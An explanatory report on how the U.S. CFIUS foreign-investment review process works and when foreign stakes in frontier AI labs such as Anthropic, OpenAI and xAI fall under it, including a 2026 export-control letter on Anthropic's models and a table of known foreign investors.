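# How security vetting of foreign investors shapes who governs frontier AI labs

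## What is a security review of foreign investment, and how does it run?

A security review of foreign investment is a procedure in which a government decides whether a foreigner's purchase of all or part of a domestic business endangers national security. The government can then approve the deal, attach conditions to it or block it. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts these reviews. The Treasury chairs the committee, which is made up of cabinet departments and White House offices. Its best-known cases concern ports, steel and computer chips, but its powers now also affect frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies are American or have American owners, and some have sold stakes to foreign investors.

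### Shares, seats and outside money

A company that needs more money than it earns can borrow, or it can sell equity, which is part ownership of the company. If an investor pays $1 billion for new shares and the company is then worth $100 billion, including that money, the investor has a 1% equity stake. That stake is a claim to 1% of any profits the company distributes, and to 1% of the price if someone buys the whole company.

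An investor's power over a company need not match the money it puts in. Voting shares let their holders vote on shareholder decisions, above all the election of the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions. Some shares carry many votes and others none. Large investors often also bargain for a board seat, which lets them choose a director, or settle for an observer seat. A board observer may attend meetings and see the board papers but cannot vote. Those papers describe the company's plans, its finances and sometimes its technology. Under the U.S. Code (2018), the official compilation of federal law, observer rights, like board membership, can bring a foreigner's minority stake under review.

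Frontier labs sell equity because they have to pay for training a model before it earns anything. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. By the time the model brings in income, the lab is usually already paying for a bigger successor. An ordinary venture capital fund, which spreads its money over dozens of start-ups, cannot make many investments that large. Most investors that can are large technology companies, the biggest asset managers and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds such as Singapore's GIC or Abu Dhabi's Mubadala).

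Gulf investors in particular have money on the necessary scale. According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, Saudi investors completed ten acquisitions of American companies that year, and the few with a published price totaled $58.5 billion. Some Gulf state money has reached the labs. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, described Abu Dhabi as a part-owner of Anthropic and contrasted that with the company's stated wish to keep AI away from repressive governments.

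### How CFIUS came by its powers

Gulf oil money was also the reason CFIUS exists. In the 1970s, members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, were investing their new income in American stocks and bonds, and some critics suspected political motives. President Gerald Ford set up the committee by executive order in 1975. According to a Treasury memorandum quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, its purpose was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions". The early committee monitored investment, wrote analyses and gave advice, but it could not stop a deal.

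Congress changed that in 1988, after Japanese companies had begun buying American firms with defence business. The Exon-Florio amendment to the Defense Production Act gave the President power to block a foreign purchase on security grounds. The power covered only mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that "could result in foreign control", wording that was still in the U.S. Code (2006), so it did not apply to investments that stopped short of control.

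The next change followed a political row in 2006, when Dubai Ports World, a company from the United Arab Emirates, was taking over a British firm's commercial operations at six American ports. Members of Congress responded with more than 25 bills on foreign investment, and the company sold the port operations to an American buyer. In 2007, the Foreign Investment and National Security Act put the committee itself, which had rested on executive orders, into statute and required it to tell Congress more about its decisions.

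The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) is the law that matters most for AI companies. Congress passed it mainly out of concern about Chinese investment in advanced American technology. The act extended review to some non-controlling minority stakes in "TID US businesses", which deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It also made some filings compulsory. Without FIRRMA, the committee would have no jurisdiction over a sovereign fund buying a few per cent of a lab, with an observer seat but no control.

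### Who sits on the committee

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has nine full members: the heads of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor are non-voting members. Five White House offices, including the National Security Council, observe, and the Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farming.

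The committee's makeup creates some disagreement, because the Treasury and Commerce departments have reasons to welcome foreign capital that the Pentagon does not share. The committee used to have less technical expertise, but in 2025 the Treasury opened an Office of Research and Analysis staffed with scientists, engineers and data specialists. In *CFIUS at 50* (2026), the law firm Kirkland & Ellis expects them to examine what a company's technology can do and what a foreign investor would learn from access to it. For an AI lab, those questions are harder to answer than whether its product is on an export-control list.

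### A case from filing to decision

When a foreign fund agrees to buy a stake in an American AI company, the parties first decide whether to tell CFIUS. Filing is voluntary for most deals, but compulsory for certain purchases by foreign governments and certain deals involving critical technologies. If they file, the parties choose between a short form and a long one.

The short form, called a declaration, costs nothing to file, and the committee has 30 days to respond. It can clear the deal, ask for the long form, open a review on its own authority, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the filing. In the last case, they can still close the deal, but without the legal protection of clearance.

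The long form is a notice, for which the U.S. Department of the Treasury charges $300,000 if the deal is worth $750 million or more. A notice starts a 45-day review. The Director of National Intelligence delivers an analysis of the threat within the first 30 days. The parties normally have three business days to answer each question the committee sends them. If doubts remain, the committee opens an investigation, which lasts up to another 45 days and can be extended once, by 15 days, in extraordinary circumstances. A deal that would give a foreign government control also goes to investigation unless senior officials decide during the review that it will do no harm.

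CFIUS must assess risk in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is whether the foreign investor has the intent and capability to harm American security. Vulnerability is how far the nature of the target's business leaves it open to such harm. Consequence is the damage that could reasonably follow if the investor exploited that vulnerability. With a frontier lab, the committee might ask whether a fund's home government would press it for secrets, whether the fund's rights would bring it near the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and what a rival state could do with a copy. The committee needs credible evidence, and it must find that other laws are not enough to deal with the problem. The test is confined to national security, so a worry that an investor would push a lab to release models too fast would count only if someone could state it as a security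 risk.

When the committee finds a risk it can accept under certain conditions, it negotiates a mitigation agreement that makes those conditions binding, and the deal goes ahead. When time runs short, the parties usually ask to withdraw the notice and file it again, which restarts the review period. Withdrawal needs the committee's approval, and in practice it gives the two sides more time to negotiate. In most of the 2025 withdrawals, CFIUS had already told the parties that their deal posed a security risk. Other parties withdraw permanently and abandon the deal.

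If neither conditions nor withdrawal resolves the case, it goes to the President, who has 15 days to decide. To block a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might act to impair national security, and must conclude that other laws don't adequately protect it. Courts may not review those findings or the order itself. Companies can still sue over the fairness of the procedure, though such suits have had little success recently.

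Officially, a case can take up to 120 days. Refiling adds more time, and so does a government shutdown, because the deadlines pause when funding lapses. Lapses in late 2025 and early 2026 paused them for over 120 days in total. The process is slow for companies that may raise money twice in a year. Since 2025, the Treasury has been piloting a "Known Investor" scheme in which frequent investors from allied countries supply details about themselves in advance.

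### Safe harbour, and the deals nobody filed

Parties often file voluntarily to gain a legal protection called safe harbour. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, neither the committee nor the President can reopen it unless the parties gave false or incomplete information or seriously broke a mitigation agreement.

A deal that nobody filed never gets this protection. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought the American audio-visual equipment maker Jupiter Systems in 2020, and President Trump ordered it to sell in 2025. Suirui did not comply, so the Justice Department sued. Kirkland & Ellis reports that a federal court in Washington has rejected the company's due-process arguments and granted an injunction to move the sale forward. HieFo, which has Chinese owners, bought chip-making assets from the New Jersey company EMCORE in 2024, and in January 2026 it too received an order to sell.

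The committee searches for such deals using press coverage, commercial databases, public tips and classified intelligence. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, examined 90 more closely, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine. The parties to two more deals filed after the committee contacted them. The committee is unlikely to miss a large foreign stake in a frontier lab, because the press would report it, but it might miss a small one held through a chain of funds.

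### What the public can see

Most of this process is confidential, and only a presidential decision has to be made public. The law exempts everything the parties file from freedom-of-information requests and forbids officials to publish it. CFIUS will neither confirm nor deny that it has received a filing about a given deal. Officials may share material with Congress, courts and, for security purposes, allied governments, and the parties may discuss the deal publicly.

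The annual figures therefore include counts by country and industry but hardly any names. Some of the general conclusions are also secret. Congress requires a yearly assessment of whether any country has a coordinated strategy to buy up American companies in critical technologies. For 2025, the public version consists of a statement that no meaningful unclassified summary is possible.

### The 2025 figures

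CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025: 140 declarations and 207 notices. It cleared 92 of the declarations and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. Of the notices, 114 (55%) went on to an investigation. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven on security grounds and three for commercial reasons. The seven include cases where CFIUS could find no conditions that would work and cases where the parties refused the conditions it offered. Fifteen notices ended in clearance with a mitigation agreement.

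These figures count filings, so a deal that is withdrawn and refiled appears twice. This matters most for China, whose investors filed the most notices, 33, of which Kirkland & Ellis estimates at least 18 were repeats. When each deal is counted once, the leading countries were Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada. The UAE's position is important here because so much of the state money available to AI companies comes from Abu Dhabi.

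Outright refusal is rare. For notices from 2022 to 2024, CFIUS reported clearing 95% of deals, including 13% with mitigation. The parties abandoned 5%, and 0.3% reached the President. But the number of blocked deals is a poor measure of the committee's influence. Investors know what it dislikes, and some will reshape a deal or never propose it, which no statistic captures.

Presidents have blocked eleven transactions since 1990, nine of them since 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) has the full list:

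| Year | US business or asset | Acquirer | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | MAMCO | CATIC | Aerospace |
| 2012 | Four wind farms | Ralls | Renewable energy |
| 2016 | Aixtron | Grand Chip | Semiconductors |
| 2017 | Lattice Semiconductor | Canyon Bridge | Semiconductors |
| 2018 | Qualcomm | Broadcom | Semiconductors |
| 2020 | StayNTouch | Shiji | Software |
| 2020 | Musical.ly | ByteDance | Digital platform (order not enforced) |
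| 2024 | Real estate | MineOne | Cryptocurrency mining |
| 2025 | U.S. Steel | Nippon Steel | Steel (order not enforced) |
| 2025 | Jupiter Systems | Suirui | Audio-visual equipment |
| 2026 | EMCORE | HieFo | Semiconductors |

Nine of the eleven acquirers had Chinese owners; the exceptions were Broadcom, then based in Singapore, and Nippon Steel. A later president can also reverse a block. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, but President Trump had CFIUS review it again and let it proceed under an agreement that gives the US government some rights in the company.

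None of the eleven orders concerned a frontier lab. The closest in subject were the four semiconductor cases. Every order targeted an outright acquisition of a company, its assets or land, whereas foreign funds have bought minority stakes in the labs. Because a President has to announce a block, the absence of labs from the list is solid evidence that no President has blocked an investment in one. CFIUS could still have cleared such an investment, attached conditions to it or talked the investor out of it, and the public would know only if one of the parties chose to disclose it.

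## When does a foreign stake in an AI lab fall under review?

CFIUS can review a foreign stake in a frontier lab if the stake gives the investor control of the company. It can also review a smaller stake if that stake carries certain rights and the company is a TID US business. Neither test depends on the amount invested. The Treasury defined these terms in 2020 in the regulations implementing FIRRMA (31 CFR part 800), before chatbots were widely used, so applying them to AI labs takes some interpretation.

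### Control

The control test applies to American businesses in every industry. Control nominally means the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", according to *CFIUS Shifts Focus of Critical Technology Mandatory Notifications to Export Controls*, a note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. In practice, CFIUS has long interpreted control more broadly, as something closer to "substantial influence".

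The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) defines control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the investor uses that power. It can come from a dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a special share or a contract. Important matters include the sale of major assets, the closure of research facilities, significant contracts, the appointment of senior managers and the rules for handling secret technical information. An investor with 5% of a lab and a contractual veto over its data-centre deals might therefore have control. Some ordinary protections for small shareholders, such as the right to buy more shares when the company issues new ones or to block a sale of all its assets, don't count as control. A holding of 10% or less also falls outside the test if the investor bought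 it purely as a passive investment.

A deal meets the control test if it "could result in control", whatever control arrangements the contract describes, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *§ 800.301 Transactions that are covered control transactions*.

### The rights that bring in a small stake

Most foreign money in the labs has bought minority stakes, so the test that usually matters is the one for a covered investment. As FindLaw's *Covered investment* reproduces the definition, a non-controlling stake in a TID US business qualifies if it gives the foreign investor any one of these:

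- access to material non-public technical information that the business holds;
- a board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate a director;
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about sensitive personal data, critical technologies or certain critical infrastructure.

There is no minimum size. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the rules can reach stakes of 1% or less.

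The board right is the simplest to apply, because it is easy to tell whether an investor has an observer seat. Access to technical information is harder to judge. FindLaw's *Material nonpublic technical information* includes an example in which a foreign fund buys 5% of a company, which agrees to tell the fund when it completes a prototype. The notice contains no technical detail, so the fund has not received technical information in the legal sense. By analogy, a lab could tell an investor that a training run had finished without sharing technical information, but handing over the training method might count as sharing it.

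Under this rule, "technical information" covers secrets about critical infrastructure and secrets needed to make a critical technology. If a lab is a TID US business solely because of its users' data, its training methods don't qualify, however valuable they are. The same limit applies to decisions. An investor's say in whether the lab trains on its users' conversations may count as involvement in a decision about sensitive personal data, but a say in when the lab releases its next model is covered only if that model is itself a critical technology.

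Buying shares on a stock exchange normally gives an investor none of the three rights. In June 2026, Freifeld and Shepardson reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Anthropic had confidentially filed to list its shares. Once a lab is listed, a foreign fund can buy a small holding, vote its shares and read the published accounts without making a covered investment.

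### What makes a lab a TID US business

TID stands for technology, infrastructure and data. A business qualifies if it develops or makes a critical technology, performs certain functions for listed critical infrastructure, or maintains or collects sensitive personal data on American citizens. A subsidiary's work is enough to qualify its parent. In FindLaw's example of a covered investment, the investor buys into a parent company whose wholly owned subsidiary designs the critical technology.

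Infrastructure is the least likely reason for a lab to fall under review. The Treasury's list includes undersea cables, major internet exchange points and parts of the power grid, and it specifies what a company must do with each, such as own or operate it. The list doesn't include AI models or data centres in general, though it does include data centres at an undersea cable's landing point. A lab that rents its computing power from cloud companies would not qualify this way. If a lab builds its own power supply, it would need to check the electricity entries.

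MLex (2026) reported that Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, had named data centres in June as a concern alongside AI itself. But CFIUS can only act on that concern in a deal that already falls within its jurisdiction.

### Do chat records count as sensitive personal data?

Users' conversations with an AI lab's chatbot probably count as sensitive personal data under the Treasury Department's 2020 rule, though not under the category that mentions chat. To count, the data must belong to a listed category and the business must be of a certain kind.

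A business meets the first test if, at any point in the past twelve months, it held identifiable data in the listed categories on more than a million people. It also meets the test if it aims to collect data on that many people and the data is an integral part of its main products. A business that tailors its products to American security agencies or their staff meets the test regardless of how many people it has data on. This would include a lab that builds a version of its chatbot for an intelligence agency.

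The listed categories include private emails, messages and chats between users, but only if a main purpose of the product is to let people communicate with one another. On a natural reading, this excludes chatbot conversations, because the user is not writing to another user. Two other categories fit better: data relating to a person's physical, mental or psychological health, and data that could reveal financial distress. People tell chatbots about their symptoms, moods and debts, and a lab with tens of millions of account holders almost certainly stores such details about more than a million of them.

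Once a business has medical data on a million people, holding the data is enough. The Treasury included a purpose test only for businesses that have not yet reached that number. The wording therefore gives little support to a lab that objects that it never set out to collect medical data and that the details are scattered through free text. A lab that really stripped out identities would have a better argument, because anonymised records don't count unless someone could reverse the process.

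HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June 2026 to allow it to collect users' citizenship. Nationality is not on the list of sensitive personal data, but knowing a user's citizenship could make the rest of their record easier to trace to a real person. The definitions cover data that a business maintains or collects, so it is unclear whether personal details absorbed into a model during training count. Pilkerton has said that in biotechnology cases CFIUS asks whether models are being trained on personal data.

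Judging from the text, a lab with a popular chatbot is very likely already a TID US business, whatever happens to export controls. A research lab with no product and no users would have to qualify through its technology.

### Do AI models count as critical technologies?

eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* defines critical technologies for investment review. It relies on lists that other agencies keep for other purposes rather than a separate list. The definition covers weapons and military services on the US Munitions List, nuclear equipment and materials, and dangerous germs and toxins. It also covers many items on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of civilian products with possible military uses, if the Commerce Department controls them under international agreements, for regional stability or because they help with covert listening. The last group is "emerging and foundational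 technologies" that Commerce controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The definition does not name AI models, so a model qualifies only if Commerce controls it in one of these ways. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added some models' weights to the Commerce Control List in January 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the withdrawal as a rescission, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

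The difference could matter to an investor. An entry that is still in the regulations might make the weights it describes a critical technology, even if nobody enforces the licence requirement. If the entry has been removed, it can no longer be a basis for treating them that way. Both points are inferences, and because CFIUS works in confidence, outsiders can't tell whether it has ever taken a view.

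Labs may also qualify through products other than their models. Advanced AI chips are on the control list, so a lab that designs its own could count. Using another company's chips is not enough, because the business must itself produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop the technology. The list also includes some encryption software, which many software companies write.

### How an export control becomes an investment control

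Because the definition refers to other agencies' lists, Commerce can widen CFIUS's reach without the Treasury changing its own regulations. Suppose Commerce adds a type of AI model to its list on grounds of regional stability. The model becomes a critical technology, and any lab that develops one becomes a TID US business if it was not one already. A foreigner who buys 2% of that lab and gets a board observer seat is then making a covered investment. The lab's training secrets now count as technical information, and a say over the model's release counts as involvement in a substantive decision. If exporting the model to the investor's country would require a licence, the parties must also report the deal to CFIUS before they close it.

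Investment review is linked to export controls because a foreign company that needs a licence to buy a technology could otherwise learn it without one by taking a board seat. Congress passed the export-control act and FIRRMA together, and Linklaters' *"Emerging and Foundational Technologies" Update* calls them sister legislation.

Section 1758 was supposed to keep the category up to date. It requires the President to run a continuing interagency process to identify technologies that are essential to national security and missing from the older lists. The process must include a public comment period and draw on what CFIUS has learned from its cases. Commerce then sets controls on the technologies identified and reports to CFIUS at least every 180 days. In 2022, Linklaters found that Commerce had been slow to identify such technologies. The department had no statutory definition of "emerging"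 or "foundational", and it eventually replaced both terms with "Section 1758 technologies".

### When the parties must file

A duty to file arises in two situations, both described in eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*.

One filing requirement applies when a foreign investor acquires a "substantial interest" in a TID US business and a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* defines the first as at least 25% of the votes in the American business, and the second as at least 49% of the votes in the investor, held by a single foreign state. The requirement covers all TID US businesses, including those that qualify only because of their data.

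When a government invests through a chain of companies, the rule treats a company that holds more than half of another as holding all of it. Suppose a government owns 75% of a holding company, which owns 51% of the investor. The government's share of the investor is then 75%, and the parties must file. If the holding company owns only 49% of the investor, the two shares are multiplied, which gives the government 36.75%. That is below the 49% threshold, so the parties don't have to file on this ground. For an investment fund, the rule counts only the government's share of the firm that manages it. A government could supply 90% of a fund's money without reaching the threshold if it held less than 49% of the manager.

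The other duty applies when the American business makes or develops a critical technology and would need a licence to export it to the investor. Cleary Gottlieb stresses that the licence question is hypothetical, so it doesn't matter whether the company has ever exported the technology or plans to. The stake has no minimum size, so 1% with an observer seat is enough. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) confirmed in September that critical technology is still the point to check early.

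The test also applies to anyone who holds 25% or more of the investor. In one of the regulation's examples, a company based in a country that needs no licence buys an American manufacturer. The parties must still file, because someone from a country that does need a licence holds a quarter of the buyer's voting shares.

Most of the exceptions that let companies export without a licence don't count in this test, but three of them, including one for encryption products, remove the duty to report. A lab could therefore be a TID US business because of its encryption code and still not have to report a foreign observer.

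When a filing is compulsory, the parties must submit it at least 30 days before completion. Investors sometimes try to save time by buying the shares first and taking the board rights after CFIUS has finished. But Covington (2023) pointed to Treasury guidance that defines completion as the earliest date on which any ownership interest changes hands, so the 30 days are counted back from the share purchase even if the rights come months later. This constrains labs that want to close a funding round in a couple of weeks.

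The duty to file depends on whether the technology was critical when the parties signed a binding agreement. If Commerce adds the technology to a list between signing and completion, the parties don't have to file, although CFIUS may gain the power to review the deal.

### Which investors get easier treatment

According to the law firm Carter Ledyard, certain investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are "excepted investors", whose stakes are not covered investments unless they give control. A British pension manager that qualified could therefore take a board seat at an American lab without CFIUS having jurisdiction. If the manager bought control of the lab, CFIUS could review the purchase, but the licence-based duty to file would not apply.

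To qualify for the exemption, an investor based in an exempt country such as Britain must also meet the Treasury's conditions on its board and shareholders. At least three-quarters of its directors, and at least three-quarters of its board observers, must be nationals of the exempt countries or the United States. Any foreign shareholder with 10% or more must also come from an exempt country, so a British fund that is 15% owned by a Gulf state would not qualify. An investor that stops meeting the conditions within three years of a deal can lose the exemption for that deal. Singapore, Japan and the Gulf states are not exempt, although some of the world's largest funds are based there.

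Foreigners can also invest through an American fund. Such a fund usually has a general partner, which chooses and manages the investments, and limited partners, which supply most of the money. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* allows a foreign limited partner to sit on the fund's advisory committee without making its indirect stake a covered investment. For this to apply, the general partner must not be foreign, and it alone must manage the fund. The committee must not control the fund's investments, and the foreign partner must not be able to dismiss the general partner on its own or see the target's technical information.

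If a foreign limited partner does get technical information, its indirect stake can need a declaration even when the fund's own stake does not. The mandatory-filing regulation includes an example in which a fund takes 10% of a critical-technology company and a board seat. The fund has no duty to file, but one of its foreign limited partners receives the company's technical information, so that partner's indirect stake must be declared. CFIUS often asks who the limited partners are. Covington advises funds to find out before they file, because they have two days to answer once a short-form case has begun.

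### Did the June 2026 letter make Anthropic's models critical technologies?

On 12 June 2026, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, or to release them to foreign nationals anywhere. It used an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public rule-making.

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce relied on two legal powers. Section 744.22(b) of its export regulations allows it to demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second power comes from the part of section 1758 codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1). Harvard Law Review identifies the same two powers from the published letter.

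The military-intelligence power lets Commerce restrict exports because of who might receive an item. Using that power does not by itself make the item a critical technology for investment review. The definition of critical technologies does, however, include technologies controlled under Section 1758. Mayer Brown's analysis does not discuss CFIUS, so what follows is inference from the legal texts.

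The models probably became critical technologies on 12 June. Section 1758 allows Commerce to set "interim controls", and the statute's example is "informing a person that a license is required for export". Commerce told Anthropic that it needed an export license and cited the provision. Freifeld and Shepardson quote an export-control expert who said the department had never used this power before. Linklaters had described earlier controls that were issued through regulations, so the use of a letter seems to have been what was new.

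The best argument against this reading is that Commerce may have skipped a step. The power covers technology that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked whether the department had followed that process. In a partial answer, reported by S&P Global (2026) in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the kind of letter Commerce had sent does not require one.

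If Kessler is wrong about the law, the control was defective, and a lawyer could argue that the models were never validly "controlled under section 1758". But the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and few investors would risk a deal on their own view that an order in force was void. A lawsuit by an Anthropic customer might have settled the question, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the case ended after access to the models returned.

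Most criticism of the letter concerns whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Harvard Law Review doubts that it is, because the user sees answers and never the weights. This objection is serious for customers but much less so for CFIUS, because the letter also covered sending the model itself out of the country, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. A control on the weights alone would be enough to make Anthropic a developer of critical technology, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the "cleanest fit" for export-control law. Mayer Brown's doubt about whether the models meet the legal definition of "technology" does matter for CFIUS. Part of that definition is being needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Commerce did not identify any such item.

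Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would have lost their status as critical technologies when the controls ended. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations. The other controls remained until 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a licence any longer. With no control under section 1758, that ground for calling them critical technologies no longer applied. This too is an inference, but the definition leaves little room for another reading.

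For 18 days, the licence rule would have required nearly any foreign investor taking a board seat at Anthropic to file. Whether a licence is needed normally depends on the investor's country, but the letter required one for every foreigner. Only excepted investors and some investors investing through American funds would have been exempt. It is less clear whether the rule would have covered an agreement signed in those 18 days and completed in August. The regulation fixes the technology's status at signing but sets no date for deciding whether an export would need a licence, and by August an export would not have needed one.

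An investor in another lab might not know about such a control, because Commerce sends is-informed letters privately. The text of this one became public because Bloomberg published it. The House members asked whether other AI developers had received one. Kessler has said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control in a holding category it keeps for newly sensitive items. Because Commerce controls that category for regional stability, any lab's models that met the entry's terms would probably become critical technologies.

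### One fund, four deals

In the table's examples, a fund wholly owned by a state outside the four exempt countries wants to buy into an American lab. The lab has a popular chatbot, so its data very likely makes it a TID US business. None of its technology needs an export licence unless the table states otherwise.

| What the fund buys | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
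| 3%, with no special rights | No | No |
| 3%, with an observer seat | Yes | No |
| 3%, with an observer seat, while the model needs an export licence | Yes | Usually |
| 26% of the votes | Almost certainly | Yes, if CFIUS can review it |

CFIUS has no jurisdiction over a foreign fund's $15 billion purchase of 3% of an AI lab worth $500 billion as long as the fund stays passive, even if a foreign government owns the fund. If the lab later gives the fund an observer seat, the change in rights can be a covered investment, which CFIUS may review, although the fund buys no more shares.

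With the observer seat included from the start, CFIUS can review the deal, but the parties don't have to file because the fund has far less than 25% of the votes and none of the lab's technology needs a licence. They might well file anyway, to get safe harbour for a $15 billion investment. CFIUS's power to review the deal depends on the lab's data. If the lab had no users and no controlled technology, CFIUS could not review the same seat at the same price.

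An export licence requirement for the model usually makes filing compulsory, at least 30 days before the fund receives any shares. The model counts as a critical technology if Commerce has put it on its list for one of the qualifying reasons or controls it under section 1758. A requirement based only on Commerce's military-intelligence power does not make the model a critical technology, so filing remains voluntary. Filing is also voluntary if the fund signed before the control took effect, or if the licence requirement covers neither the fund's country nor its major owners.

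At 26% of the votes, the fund passes the 25% threshold, and its government passes the 49% one, so the parties must file even if the lab has no controlled technology. This duty applies only to deals that CFIUS can review. In theory, a 26% stake might amount to neither control nor a covered investment if someone else held a majority and the fund took no board seat or other special right. In practice, an investor that large would normally ask for a board seat, and 26% may be enough for control where the other votes are widely spread. The 25% threshold counts only votes, so the fund could buy 26% of the company in non-voting shares without reaching it.

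## Which foreign investors hold stakes in the frontier labs?

The known foreign shareholders of the frontier labs are mostly state funds from Singapore and the Gulf, along with the Japanese investment group SoftBank and a few Asian chip makers. The labs usually announce who took part in a funding round but seldom what each investor paid. They say even less about the rights attached to the shares, although CFIUS's jurisdiction usually depends on those rights.

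| Investor | Home | Lab | Amount known | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japan | OpenAI | $64.6 billion committed, for about 13% | SoftBank's announcements |
| GIC | Singapore (state) | Anthropic | Over $4.5 billion | Press report |
| Temasek | Singapore (state) | Anthropic | None | Anthropic's announcement |
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi (state) | Anthropic | $500 million, in 2024 | Bankruptcy court filing |
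| MGX | Abu Dhabi (state-backed) | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | None | Company announcements and press reports |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar (state) | Anthropic, xAI | None | xAI's announcements; a share-trading site for Anthropic |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia (state) | xAI | $3 billion | Humain's announcement |
| Samsung and SK hynix | South Korea | Anthropic | None | Anthropic's announcement |
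| TSMC | Taiwan | Anthropic | Part of a $26 billion share sale | Anthropic's prospectus |

Google DeepMind is not in the table because it has no outside shareholders of its own. It belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose shares foreigners can buy.

### FTX's shares in Anthropic

Abu Dhabi's first known stake in Anthropic came from the bankruptcy of the crypto exchange FTX, which had bought Anthropic shares for $500 million in 2021. FTX's administrators had to sell the shares to repay its customers, and a judge approved the sale in February 2024. By then the holding was about 8% of Anthropic and worth more than $1 billion, according to The Block.

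Anthropic had some say in who the new owners would be. CNBC's anonymous sources said Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money and that its executives had cited national security, according to The Block. Other sovereign wealth funds remained possible buyers, and CNBC's sources said Abu Dhabi's Mubadala was interested.

In a bankruptcy court filing that March, FTX named the largest buyer as ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to Mubadala. It was to buy 16,664,167 shares at about $30 each, for a total of $500 million, the same amount FTX had paid for its entire holding. *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile by the private-share trading company Augment, puts the total from the sale at a reported $884 million. If that figure is right, Mubadala bought a little over half of the shares on offer, and its stake would have been 4% or 5% of Anthropic at the time. Later funding rounds will have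 diluted that percentage.

The purchase is much better documented than the Saudi exclusion, since the buyer, price and share count come from a court filing and the exclusion comes from unnamed people. If CNBC's sources were right, Anthropic was vetting its investors on security grounds without an order from any government. The reported reason, "national security", does not by itself explain why Anthropic would accept investment from Abu Dhabi but not Saudi Arabia, since both are Gulf monarchies that invest through state funds and do business with China.

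### Anthropic's later funding rounds

GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, has the best-documented foreign stake in Anthropic. It invested in the $13 billion round of September 2025. In February 2026, GIC (2026) announced that it had led a $30 billion round with the American firm Coatue, at a valuation of $380 billion. In May 2026, it was one of six co-leaders, ranked below four lead investors, in a $65 billion round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

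GIC's stake in Anthropic is modest, even though it has been a lead investor, a role that normally includes negotiating a round's price and main terms. EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that GIC put just over $4.5 billion into the three rounds, which together raised $108 billion. At the price of Anthropic's stock-market launch in November, GIC's shares were worth about $15 billion, or roughly 1.4% of a company valued at a little over $1 trillion.

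In its May announcement, Anthropic (2026) also listed MGX, Temasek, Baillie Gifford and Brookfield among its significant investors, but did not give the amounts they invested. MGX is an AI investment company that Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 founded in 2024. Temasek is Singapore's other big state investor, and Baillie Gifford and Brookfield are Scottish and Canadian asset managers. Baillie Gifford and Brookfield come from countries whose investors can qualify for exemption from CFIUS's rules on minority stakes, but GIC, Temasek and MGX do not.

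Samsung and SK hynix, the South Korean memory-chip makers, invested in the same round, and Anthropic called them strategic infrastructure partners. Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, also lists the Qatar Investment Authority as an investor in the February round, though its listing is weaker evidence than an announcement by the company or the investor.

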